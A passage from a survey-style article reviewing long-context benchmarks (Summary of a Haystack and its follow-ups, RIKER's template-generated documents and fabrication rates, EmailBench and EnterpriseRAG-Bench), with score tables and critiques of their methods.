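Deciding whether a bullet covers an insight takes judgement, whereas comparing document numbers is mechanical. To measure agreement on coverage, two of the researchers and two professional annotators independently marked the same 35 summaries, which involved 240 insights. The correlation between their coverage marks averaged 0.77. When they agreed that a summary covered an insight, they chose the same bullet 95% of the time.

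Two professional annotators then marked 200 summaries, and five language models marked the same ones. These are the results for the human markers and four of the models:

| Marker | Correlation with human marks | Same bullet chosen | Cost of 200 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.770 | 95.0% | $325 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.751 | 89.3% | $15.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.716 | 88.9% | $6.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.677 | 87.9% | $23.80 |
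| GPT-3.5 | 0.495 | 86.7% | $1.30 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to the human markers, but it cost twice as much as GPT-4o and Google limited how fast the researchers could use it. They chose GPT-4o, which cost about a fiftieth as much as human markers. Giving it nine worked examples raised the correlation only from 0.716 to 0.719 and nearly quadrupled the price. The gap between GPT-4o's 0.716 and the human markers' 0.770 is approximate, because the human figure comes from the 35 shared summaries and GPT-4o's comes from the 200.

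GPT-4o also gave coverage scores about six points higher than the human ones on average. The gap was about one point for summaries by GPT-3.5 and almost ten for its own. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro overrated GPT-4o's summaries by just as much, so the cause is less likely to be favouritism than something in GPT-4o's writing that makes its points seem more complete to models than to people. Length was not the cause, as longer bullets were not overrated by more. A difference of three or four coverage points between two systems may therefore come from GPT-4o's marking.

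### The 2024 results

Laban and colleagues tested ten models, all since replaced by newer ones. In the full-context condition, a model received the whole haystack. In the retrieval condition, it received only the 15,000 tokens (about 16 documents) that a search method ranked highest. In the oracle condition, the ranking came from the truth record, so the model received the documents with the most insights on the subtopic. A fourth condition chose documents at random.

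The oracle's 15,000 tokens were too few to fit all the relevant documents. The researchers calculate that a perfect system would therefore get a citation score of about 84 at this length.

The table gives scores for four of the models. Rerank 3, a commercial product from Cohere, was the best of the real search methods.

| System | Coverage, full context | Citation, full context | Joint, full context | Joint, Rerank 3 | Joint, oracle |
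|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 28.9 |
| Two people | – | – | – | – | 56.1 |

Most of the models could report what was in a long text but could not correctly cite the documents it came from. With the full haystack, 28% of the documents GPT-4o cited were correct, and it cited only 13% of those it should have. Its citation score was lower than the 21.9 it got with a random selection of documents that left out most of the right ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, and the only model that did better with the full haystack than with documents selected by Rerank 3.

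The high coverage scores are less impressive than they look because each insight is repeated in several documents. If an insight is in six of 100 documents, a random selection of 16 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one that contains it. Claude 3 Opus scored 56.5 for coverage with random documents, 76.2 with the full haystack and 81.4 with the oracle, so reading everything added only about 20 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that good coverage does not require retrieval if the model is capable enough. That holds for facts repeated this often, but a fact in only one document would have a 16% chance of being in the random selection.

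Better retrieval mainly improved the citations, because it removed documents that a model might wrongly cite. A crude method that counted shared keywords did about as well as two methods that compared meanings. With Claude 3 Opus, the keyword method led to a joint score of 28.6, and the other two led to 26.5 and 26.7.

The human score of 56.1 comes from ten summaries, five of conversations and five of news, written by two professional annotators. They worked in the oracle condition, which cut their reading from about 100,000 tokens to 15,000, because the researchers considered it impractical to have people read the full haystack. They had up to two hours for each summary, could search the text for words, and were not allowed to use AI. Their citation scores kept rising through the session as they found more documents for each point.

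Three models had higher coverage than the two people, who scored 74.5. The human lead came from citations, where people scored 73.9 and the best model scored 64.1. A breakdown in the paper's appendix gives 76.7 for this human score, without explaining the difference. The ten tasks may have been easier or harder than average, and the paper does not give the models' scores on those ten alone. The two annotators also tended to write slightly more bullets than the number they were given, which can raise coverage and is never penalised. The 11-point lead makes it likely that people were ahead in 2024, but with so few summaries the size of the lead is uncertain. The researchers expect that more time and double-checking would raise the human score of 56.1, so they do not treat it as a limit.

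### Where the relevant documents lie

In the main test, the documents were in arbitrary order. Laban and colleagues also sorted them so that all those relevant to the question came either first or last, and gave the whole haystack to three models. The joint scores were:

| Model | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Arbitrary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
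| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did best when the relevant documents were at the end of the text, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when they were at the start. These documents were next to one another in both cases, so the comparison is fair and shows that position mattered.

The experiment can't confirm the "lost in the middle" effect, although the researchers take the results as confirmation of it. In the arbitrary order, the relevant documents are both spread out and partly in the middle, and either could have lowered the score. Jain and Velingker's decoys misled Claude Opus 4.6 when scattered but not when grouped with the target, which shows how much arrangement alone can matter. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a third sorted order, with all the relevant documents together in the middle.

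Better evidence came a year later from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave models two documents per turn of a conversation and asked for an updated summary each time. In the eighth summary, equal treatment of the 16 documents would have given each pair about 12% of the citations. The newest pair got 20%, and the second and third pairs only 8% each. Because the documents were assigned to turns at random, their content cannot explain this pattern. The request for an update may partly explain the extra citations to the newest pair, but not why the models also cited the first pair more than the pairs in between.

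### Later scores

The 2025 experiment is also the main source of later SummHay scores, though it used a smaller version of the task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues kept all 92 questions but cut each haystack to 20 documents, with every insight in three of them, so that they could test models with shorter context windows. They kept the original 300-word limit on summaries but now shortened any that exceeded it. Each figure below is a joint score averaged over ten runs of every task.

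| Model | All 20 documents at once | Two documents per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 24.9 |
| o3 | 30.7 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 10.6 |

These scores can't be compared with those from 2024, because the number of documents, the amount of repetition and the treatment of overlong summaries all differ. Within the table, the best models of spring 2025 scored only about seven points higher than GPT-4o, even though they received just a fifth of the original text, so length was evidently not the only difficulty.

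Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same 92 questions with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5. They measured how much scores fall when information arrives over several turns rather than one, and found that summaries fell least of six kinds of task. For summaries, they report only the difference between the two conditions, not the score in each. The small difference may partly reflect low starting scores, since a model that starts at 30 can lose fewer points than one that starts at 90. GPT-4o's 13-point drop in the table above was much smaller than its drops on some other tasks, but it was more than half of its starting score.

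Nobody seems to have published a score on the original hundred-document task for any model released since 2024. GPT-5's near-perfect results on the NoLiMa needles suggest that current models would do much better than GPT-4o did, but listing every document that repeats a fact is a different task from finding a single needle. Other researchers have used the data differently. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), for example, includes it among four test sets but scores how relevant and consistent the cited sentences are.

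### What the task simplifies

A model wrote each document without seeing the others, so no document refers to another, corrects it or follows up on it. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that real collections have such links, and simulated company archives are meant to reproduce them. The insights also never conflict, so a summary only has to collect statements that agree. In a real study group, one student might find the Pomodoro technique helpful and another find it useless, and a good summary would report both views.

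The researchers also doubt that any system could score 100. A model may have put an insight in a document where the record does not list it, or two insights may overlap despite the checks. They do not estimate the highest possible score, so the gap between a system's score and 100 does not show how much the system could improve. The highest possible score is lower in the oracle condition because of the 15,000 tokens.

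The prompt also gives the number of insights to find, which is a more consequential simplification. Laban and colleagues included the number to keep summaries at a similar length, since longer ones tend to cover more. But a system can use it to decide when to stop looking, and someone asking a question about their own files would rarely know it. Laban and colleagues expect the task to be harder without it.

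In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of two to ten SummHay documents and asked for the insights on a subtopic but, unlike the original test, did not say how many there were. As the number of documents grew, the models found a smaller share of the insights. Belem and colleagues connect this to a mismatch between the number of points the models listed and the number of insights in the documents.

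Belem and colleagues also counted the bullets that matched no insight. SummHay does not penalize these bullets, even if the model invented them, except that they take up space. Depending on the model and the number of documents, they made up between 20% and 45% of news summaries and between 52% and 75% of conversation summaries.

Belem and colleagues call all of this content hallucinated, which is misleading. When they read more than 700 points by hand, they found that most errors were points that were too general or did not follow the instructions, for instance by straying from the subtopic. On news, outright inventions made up at most 9% of any model's errors. Some points also failed to match only because the model had merged two ideas into one. The insights are part of the problem, because the researchers noticed that many contain several pieces of information, although SummHay's design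 requires each to be a single independent fact.

The questions in the original tasks only cover subtopics that the documents discuss. The truth record made it easy for Belem and colleagues to add questions about missing ones. They paired 250 sets of documents with a related subtopic that none of the documents mentioned, and told the models to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing to report. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases and GPT-3.5 in up to 79%. The open model Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining 71% of the time on news. The models generally became less likely to decline as the number of documents increased, even though no set had more than ten.

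## RIKER: documents generated from a database

Laban and colleagues needed many rounds of checking because a language model wrote their documents and didn't always include what they had asked for. Roig's RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), from January 2026, avoids this problem by using an ordinary program instead of a language model to turn a database of invented facts into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company, which explains the choice of office documents.

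### From table rows to an answer

The program begins by filling a relational database, a set of linked tables in which an entry in one can refer to an entry in another. For each lease, the database holds the parties, the dates, the amounts, and a note of which optional clauses the contract has and which it lacks. Four rows might look like this (the names and figures are made up for illustration):

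| Lease | Lessor | Lessee | Start | End | Monthly rent | Pet deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halden Estates | Mira Costa | 1 March 2023 | 28 February 2025 | $2,400 | no clause |
| 2 | Halden Estates | Owen Pratt | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2024 | $1,850 | $300 |
| 3 | Halden Estates | Suri Vance | 1 September 2024 | 31 August 2026 | $3,100 | no clause |
| 4 | Brook Lettings | Lena Fox | 1 February 2024 | 31 January 2025 | $2,000 | $250 |

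The program then fills in templates, which are standard texts with gaps for the names, dates and amounts. With a formal template, row 2 could become "The Lessee, Owen Pratt, shall pay the Lessor, Halden Estates, a monthly rent of $1,850 from 1 January 2024 until 31 December 2024." A casual template could produce "Owen Pratt rents from Halden Estates for $1,850 a month, from the start of January 2024 to the end of December." The program also varies the order of the sections and the standard wording around them. It includes a paragraph about pets only if the row has a deposit.

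The questions also come from patterns. One of Roig's patterns asks for the total monthly rent of all the leases a lessor has in a given month. For Halden Estates in June 2024, a database query picks out the rows with that lessor, a start date on or before 30 June and an end date on or after 1 June. Leases 1 and 2 qualify, so the gold answer is $2,400 + $1,850 = $4,250. A model that answers $7,350 has included lease 3, which had not yet begun, and one that answers $6,250 has added the rent from Brook Lettings.

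The model has to work from the documents alone, all of which Roig puts in the prompt.

### Shared names and fixed wording

If a program wrote each document independently, the documents would soon contradict one another. Two people in the same department would have different managers, and the same person would be a supervisor in one evaluation and a trainee in the next. A question such as which manager gave the most evaluations in a quarter would then have no consistent answer.

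Roig therefore creates pools of names first and draws on them for every type of document. The agents who close leases, the agents who write field reports and the sales staff described in evaluations all come from the same pool. The program also makes sure that a report about a lease names the agent recorded for that lease. Roig calls the result a "Coherent Simulated Universe". It goes further than Summary of a Haystack, where no document refers to another.

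Filling in templates with a program keeps the documents consistent with the database, which a language model can't guarantee. A language model might round $1,850 to $1,900, leave it out, or add a parking fee that isn't in the database. Roig also wanted to avoid a bias that other researchers had found, in which smaller language models do better on test data they wrote themselves.

The drawback is that the text is uniform. A few dozen leases built from one set of templates will state the rent in only a handful of ways, although Roig says the variations in style stop models from exploiting surface patterns. After reading a few leases, a person knows where to find the rent in the next one. But the similarity also makes the leases easy to confuse with one another, so it's hard to say whether it raises or lowers scores overall. Roig lists other things the documents lack, including scanning errors,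 inconsistent formatting, specialist jargon and sources that disagree.

### Twelve kinds of question

RIKER sorts its questions into twelve levels. About half of the questions need one document, 40% need several, and 10% have no answer in the text.

| Level | What the question asks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Direct extraction | A stated fact, such as the monthly rent |
| 2. Indirect extraction | A simple inference, such as the length of a lease from its start and end dates |
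| 3. Conditional extraction | A fact from an optional section, such as the pet deposit |
| 4. Complex extraction | A fact that depends on several conditions within one document |
| 5. Counting | How many leases a lessor has |
| 6. Sum or average | The total monthly rent across all leases |
| 7. Comparison | Which of two lessors has more leases |
| 8. Enumeration | All the lessees of one lessor |
| 9. Multi-hop | The latest end date among a lessor's leases |
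| 10. Temporal | How many leases were active in a given quarter |
| 11. Non-existent entity | A fact about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents |
| 12. Absent information | A detail that a real lease in the collection does not include |

The order of Roig's difficulty levels is only a rough guide to how hard the questions are. Deciding which of two lessors has more leases (level 7) is easier than adding up every rent (level 6), since a small miscount often doesn't change the answer. Levels 3 and 12 overlap. Roig uses the pet deposit as the example for both, and the right answer at level 3 may also be "N/A".

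A program marks the answers against the database. It looks for an exact match with a name, extracts a number regardless of how the model formatted it, or compares two lists while ignoring their order. The questions include instructions such as "Reply with only the number" so that the program can read the answers. The same response always gets the same mark, and marking costs almost nothing. By contrast, GPT-4o tended to overrate summaries when Laban and colleagues used it to mark them. However, a model that finds the correct sum still loses the point if the program can't read its answer, and Roig doesn't report how often this happens.

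### Questions about people who do not exist

For a level 11 question, the program takes a name from the unused part of the pool. The name looks like the others, but no document contains it, so the only correct response is "Unknown" or something equivalent. If the model gives a rent for this person's lease, the answer is wrong, and nobody has to decide whether the model misread a passage or relied on a different one. A wrong answer to an ordinary question might come from an arithmetic error or a missed page.

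The answer is certainly unsupported, but the model may not have invented it. It might confuse the name with a similar one and report a real rent from that person's lease. This kind of error is even more likely at level 12, where the lease exists but has no pet clause, and the lease next to it may well have one. Roig combines the two levels into a single fabrication rate, the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, and does not report level 11 separately. The published rates are therefore less clear evidence of fabrication than the argument for them suggests.

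Fabrication rates also mean little without the other scores. At the middle text length, Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model from Meta, had a lower fabrication rate than the far larger Mistral-Large-3 (32.9% versus 40.0%), but it answered only 7.8% of single-document questions correctly.

### The January results

Roig ran 33 models on texts of 32,000 tokens, 24 on 128,000 and 11 on 200,000, with eight runs of each test. Many of the models could not accept the longer texts. These lengths are nominal, and the token totals in the paper work out to about 27,000 tokens per question for the 32,000-token texts and 98,000 for the 128,000-token texts.

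None of the leading closed models is in the main tables, so the results say nothing about OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. These are the percentages for five of the 11 models that took all three tests, from the shortest text to the longest:

| Model | Overall | Single-document | Aggregation | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 88.6 → 88.5 → 77.6 | 91.4 → 94.0 → 88.8 | 92.6 → 80.8 → 59.6 | 40.9 → 9.6 → 15.2 |
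| Qwen3-235B | 87.4 → 84.6 → 72.3 | 85.2 → 92.3 → 83.5 | 95.5 → 75.5 → 55.5 | 34.1 → 20.0 → 24.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 86.5 → 75.6 → 68.3 | 90.2 → 89.4 → 80.5 | 85.5 → 61.3 → 52.4 | 28.4 → 40.0 → 36.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 85.5 → 68.2 → 62.3 | 86.6 → 83.4 → 75.5 | 87.5 → 51.9 → 46.9 | 28.4 → 47.1 → 48.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 90.5 → 81.4 → 34.3 | 93.6 → 91.4 → 47.3 | 86.6 → 69.1 → 19.6 | 10.2 → 22.9 → 78.6 |

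Scores fell most on aggregation questions as the texts grew longer. Between the shortest and longest texts, all 11 models lost at least 31 percentage points on these questions, while eight of them lost less than 12 on single-document questions. Roig concludes that combining documents is consistently harder than reading one. That is true of every model at the two longer lengths, but at 32,000 tokens nine of the 33 models did better on aggregation, Qwen3-235B by ten points.

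GLM-4.6, a model from Z.ai, went from second place to last. The table shows it failing at everything, although Roig describes the collapse as specific to aggregation. One possible cause was endless repetition, in which a model repeats the same words until it reaches its output limit. Roig reran the test at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random. Endless answers dropped from 184 to 4 out of 4,200, yet accuracy fell further, from 37% to 27%, so repetition had caused few of the errors. GLM-4.6's sudden collapse suggests that something breaks when the text nearly fills the context window, though the results don't show whether the cause is a weakness in the model or a fault in the software running it.

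Fabrication rates at 128,000 tokens ranged from 7.9% for GLM-4.5 to 96.3% for Granite-4-Tiny, a small model from IBM. The rates at 32,000 tokens are much less reliable, because that test had only 11 absence questions, each asked eight times. The small sample probably explains why Qwen3-Next-80B seemed to fabricate four times as often with the short text as with the middle-length one, and Roig suspects this too.

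### Longer texts also contain more leases

RIKER lengthens the text by adding more business documents, so a question may also require more work. In a needle test, the text can grow without changing the question. There are 10 leases in RIKER's 32,000-token collection, 37 at 128,000 tokens and 60 at 200,000, and field reports increase from 44 to 381. Answering "What is the total monthly rent across all leases?" requires adding 10 numbers in the smallest of these collections and 60 in the largest, a sixfold increase in what Goldman and colleagues call scope.

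If a model reads each lease correctly 99% of the time, whatever the length of the text, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 10 leases right with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. The probability is 69% for 37 leases and 55% for 60, so accuracy on the total would fall by 35 points between 10 leases and 60. Many questions concern only one lessor and involve fewer leases, and Roig doesn't report how many leases each lessor has. But some of the fall in aggregation accuracy must come from the larger sums and longer lists.

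Single-document questions are a better guide to the effect of length, because each needs only one document, however large the collection. Most models lost far less on these questions. But the model still has to find the right lease among 10 in the shortest text and 60 in the longest.

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) found in *More Documents, Same Length* that increasing the number of documents made the task significantly harder, even when the length of the text and the position of the relevant information stayed constant. Their experiment doesn't isolate the number of relevant documents, which matters more for RIKER. RIKER's database would make that easy to test, since a query can count the leases that bear on each question. Comparing questions that need five leases in a short collection with questions that need five in a long one would remove most of the overlap between the effects of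 collection length and the number of relevant leases.

### The follow-up studies

Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, published in March 2026, used 172 billion tokens, eight times as many as the first study, and far more questions at each length. Roig ran 35 models at four temperatures and on three makes of chip. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so this study, like the first, did not include the leading closed models.

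For each model, Roig used the lowest fabrication rate across all temperatures and hardware. At 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%, and the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the absence questions. At 200,000 tokens, no model got below 10%. By this measure, Qwen3-Next-80B's rate at 32,000 tokens was 7.04% instead of 40.9%, so the earlier figure had been misleading.

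The ability to find facts was fairly separate from the ability to avoid inventing them. GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. Roig infers that a model's family matters more than its size, and that resistance to fabrication comes from training. The comparison between families supports this better than the comparison within the Llama family. Size seems to have had some effect among the three Llama 3.1 models, since the largest fabricated 26.5% of the time and the smallest 40.0%, though the mid-sized 70B model was the worst.

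Roig's results do not support the claim that setting the temperature to zero, as many companies do in the hope of more factual answers, increases fabrication for most models. Roig bases this claim on the finding that a higher setting gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of the 90 combinations tested. But the tests included three higher settings, so if temperature made no difference, zero would come out best about a quarter of the time, and it came out best in 47% of cases. The evidence that zero causes endless repetition is stronger. With GLM-4.7 and 200,000 tokens, 2.59% of answers never ended at a temperature of zero, compared with 0.05% at the highest setting.

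Newer models soon surpassed the earlier fabrication results. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, June 2026) gave scores for 91 models and model variants, this time including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 but still no Claude or Gemini. Lewis works for Signal65, a research firm that produced the report with Kamiwaza and had supplied the computing power for Roig's studies, so this is not an independent replication. Scores for GLM-4.6 again fell, from 92.6% to 35.8%, but the figures for older models are so close to March's that the two reports probably share many runs.

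These are Lewis's results for three of the newer models, all of which reason at length before they answer:

| Model | Single-document, 32,000 → 200,000 | Aggregation, 32,000 → 200,000 | Fabrication rate, 32,000 → 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.1 → 92.1 | 98.3 → 94.3 | 1.6 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.1 → 95.4 | 98.4 → 91.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 → 97.2 | 98.0 → 93.2 | 28.4 → 32.7 |

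GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B fabricated in fewer than 1% of cases at 200,000 tokens, a length at which every model in the March study had exceeded 10%. Accuracy on aggregation questions no longer falls sharply either. GPT-5.4 lost four points on them and did slightly better on questions that need many documents than on those that need one. It evidently handled the larger sums and longer lists that may have hurt the older models.

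Qwen3.6-27B had the highest single-document score at every length, yet it made up answers to about three in ten absence questions. When it answered without reasoning, its fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was only 14.4%. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, lowering its rate from 69.9% to 2.0%. For most of the models Lewis tested both ways, reasoning made a modest difference to overall accuracy.

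### Four corpora, one set of templates

A fresh set of documents can replace a leaked one only if models score the same on both. To test whether they do, Roig generated three more collections of about 128,000 tokens with the same settings but different random choices, and ran four models on each. The table gives the models' overall accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Second | Third | Fourth | Spread |
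|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 1.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 80.7 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 2.5 |
| Granite-4-Small | 39.9 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 34.9 | 6.1 |

Scores were consistent across repeated measurements. No model's score depended much on details such as the lessor's name, though the weakest model's varied more than the rest. Roig also points out that the ranking held, but most of the models were too far apart for this to be a hard test. The two that were close, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5, swapped places twice. In the main results at this length, Qwen3-235B, a compressed version of it, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all scored between 84.1% and 84.6%, so their order means little.

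Scores vary more when the questions or the machine change than when only the random choices do. Roig wrote four sets of 150 absence questions about one collection, and Qwen3-235B's fabrication rate ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% depending on the set. In the March study, DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 6.35% of the time on Nvidia's chips and 14.38% on AMD's, with the same questions, 32,000 tokens of text and a temperature of zero. Roig suspects that the two machines had different versions of the software that runs the models. No other model showed such a gap, but a comparison between DeepSeek-V3.1 and a rival based on one run could have favored either model, depending on the machine.

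Agreement among the four collections also cannot reveal a fault they share, because all four use the same templates and question patterns. If a model tends to misread how one template words the end date of a lease, it will make that mistake in every collection, and its scores will still agree. The agreement therefore rules out only quirks of particular names, dates and amounts, although Roig takes it as proof that RIKER measures a model's ability and not quirks of the documents. To rule out quirks of the wording, a second person would have to write new templates and fill them from the same database. The facts, questions and gold answers would stay the same, so any change in the scores would come from the text.

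## EnterpriseRAG-Bench and WinSyn: simulated company archives

In RIKER, a lease and a field report agree because a program fills in both from one database. Documents in a real office are connected more loosely. For example, people might raise a problem in an email, settle it in a meeting, record the work in a ticket, and reverse the decision in another email a month later. Two benchmarks from 2026, EnterpriseRAG-Bench and WinSyn, use language models to write archives with such connections. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has about half a million documents, while each of WinSyn's four archives has fewer than 200 emails.

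### Why researchers write their own archives

Companies almost never release their own files. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) notes that these files often contain private, proprietary or legally sensitive information. According to *CorporateBench*, a question-answering benchmark with more than 230,000 documents, companies don't want to share their internal communications, and earlier synthetic collections were too simple to replace them.

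The best-known exception is the email archive of Enron, an American energy business that failed in December 2001. During the investigation that followed, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission collected more than 600,000 emails by 158 employees from Enron's servers. The computer scientist Andrew McCallum later bought a copy for $10,000 and released it to researchers.

The Enron emails have drawbacks as a test. They come without questions or a truth record, and they contain real people's private messages. They have also been public for so long that most language models have probably been trained on some of them.

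Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) created new messages on Enron themes for *EmailBench* instead of importing the originals. They looked through the real emails for working relationships and recurring subjects, such as energy trading and regulatory filings, then used a program to generate 65 messages for the mailbox of Vince Kaminski, a vice president at Enron, around a fixed date in October 2001. The program controls the sender, subject and time of each message and leaves every third one unread, so correct answers about unread mail are easy to compute. They also added a calendar, contacts and a to-do list that refer to the same people and projects. Two of the meetings overlap on purpose, to test whether a model notices the conflict.

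The messages are invented, but many of the names, job titles and addresses are real. Singh and colleagues warn that the mailbox is therefore not anonymous and that readers should not treat the messages as statements by the people named.

Most of EmailBench's 206 tasks require a model to do more than read, such as sorting messages into folders or arranging a meeting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, completing 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its commands ran without an error. Faults in the benchmark caused some of the failures. The models had no tools for the project boards that some tasks mention, and 30 tasks name a user whose mailbox doesn't exist. Dropping the affected tasks lowered Claude's score to 28.3%, so these faults don't explain the poor result. But the score is still a poor guide to how well Claude handles email, because other faults remain. A model that moves a message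 and then checks its work still sees the message in the old place, and a marking program sometimes rejects correct percentages because it searches for a pattern as if it were literal text.

### Planning a company from the top down

Sun and colleagues work mainly at Onyx, a company that makes enterprise search software. EnterpriseRAG-Bench simulates a business called Redwood Inference, which runs AI models for customers. Before generating any of its documents, Sun and colleagues worked with a language model on five plans:

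1. An overview of the company, including its products, competitors, size and funding.
2. A list of its main initiatives.
3. A staff directory with names, roles, departments and managers.
4. A folder structure for each program the staff use.
5. Instructions, placed in the folders, on what each kind of document should contain.

They then divided the initiatives into projects of around 100 documents each. Every project has a description, a list of the documents to write and a team from the staff directory. The finished archive contains nine kinds of document:

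| Kind of document | Program | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chat threads | Slack | 285,605 |
| Emails | Gmail | 121,390 |
| Project tickets | Linear | 35,308 |
| Shared files | Google Drive | 25,108 |
| Sales and customer records | HubSpot | 15,017 |
| Meeting transcripts | Fireflies | 10,173 |
| Code changes and reviews | GitHub | 8,052 |
| Support tickets | Jira | 6,120 |
| Wiki pages | Confluence | 5,189 |

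Sun and colleagues spent most of the effort on a small core of the archive, because having the writing model read every earlier document would have kept the archive consistent but cost far too much at half a million documents. When the model wrote a project document, it had a list of related documents and could open any that already existed, so a meeting transcript could refer to a decision in an earlier ticket. Such references are the main advance on Summary of a Haystack.

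Some questions require every document on a subject. For these, the model wrote clusters of four to ten documents with the whole cluster in its context. It started from the question and spread the facts across the cluster so that no single document contained the whole answer.

The rest of the archive came from a cheaper process that gave the model much less information, which led to repetition. In a trial, Sun and colleagues gave a model only the company overview and asked for 100 documents. A second model classified over 40% of them as very similar to another document in the set. The rate varied with the model and its settings, but the repetition always appeared.

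Their solution was to plan the topics first. For each program, a model listed the topics that staff would discuss and estimated how many documents each needed. It kept dividing the topics until none had more than 500 documents. When it wrote a document, it was given the file names of the others on the same topic, which made it more likely to write about something different. Sun and colleagues say this eliminated the runaway duplication, but they don't report how many close siblings remained. Repeating the trial with topic planning would have shown how well it worked.

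Documents from the cheaper process also fit less well into the company, because the writing model had no access to the staff directory and invented colleagues who appear nowhere else. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by basing questions about people, or about several documents, on the carefully written core. A system can therefore answer these questions by finding the core documents among the rest of the archive, without having to understand the rest.

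### Misfiled, outdated and off-topic documents

Real archives are untidy, so Sun and colleagues added four kinds of noise. They moved 5% of the documents to random folders within the same program. They had a language model move another 3% to wrong but plausible places, such as a neighbouring folder. They copied some documents and changed specific facts, so that an email might contradict an older sales record. Finally, they added informal material, including folders for memes and hackathons.

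The changed copies are more useful than the misfiled documents because the makers know exactly which facts differ and can write questions about them. Misfiling affects only systems that use the folders, since a search engine that ranks documents by their text alone gives the same result wherever a file is stored.

Some of the untidiness was accidental. The model wrote suspiciously regular values, such as the time stamp 123456789, gave many invented businesses names like "ACME", and put some documents in the wrong format or folder. Its conversations also stayed on topic far more than real ones do, with few tangents, misunderstandings or interruptions. *OrgForge* (2026), another company simulator, addresses this problem by generating off-topic "watercooler" chats and labelling them in its record of events, so that a tester can measure how often a search returns them instead of evidence.

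### Ten types of question

EnterpriseRAG-Bench has 500 questions. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of finding the documents, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the final answer each time. Keyword search used BM25, a standard formula that favours documents containing the question's rarer words. Vector search ranked documents by how close their meaning was to the question's. The third system was an agent, a model that searched the folders with commands for up to ten minutes per question. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers.

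| Type | Questions | What the question requires | Keyword | Vector | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 175 | One document that shares some words with the question | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Semantic | 125 | One document described in different words | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Within a document | 40 | Facts from distant parts of one document | 85.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Project | 40 | Several documents from one project | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
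| Constrained | 30 | Choosing among similar documents by a condition | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Conflicting | 20 | Recognising that one document replaces another | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Completeness | 20 | Every relevant document | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | An informal or off-topic document | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| High-level | 10 | A general view of the company | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
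| Not found | 20 | Recognising that the answer is missing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 500 | | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

For most question types, a model read one finished document, or explored a group of related ones, and then wrote a question, a gold answer and a list of separate facts that a full answer should contain. For some types, it also listed mistakes that a distractor might cause. For example, if the question concerns a database managed by an outside firm, an answer that describes the company's own database is wrong.

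GPT-5.4 also marks the answers. It first judges whether an answer agrees with the gold answer, then checks the listed facts one by one. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of listed facts included, or 0 if the answer as a whole is wrong. A correct answer with three of four facts scores 75, while one with all four but a wrong figure scores 0.

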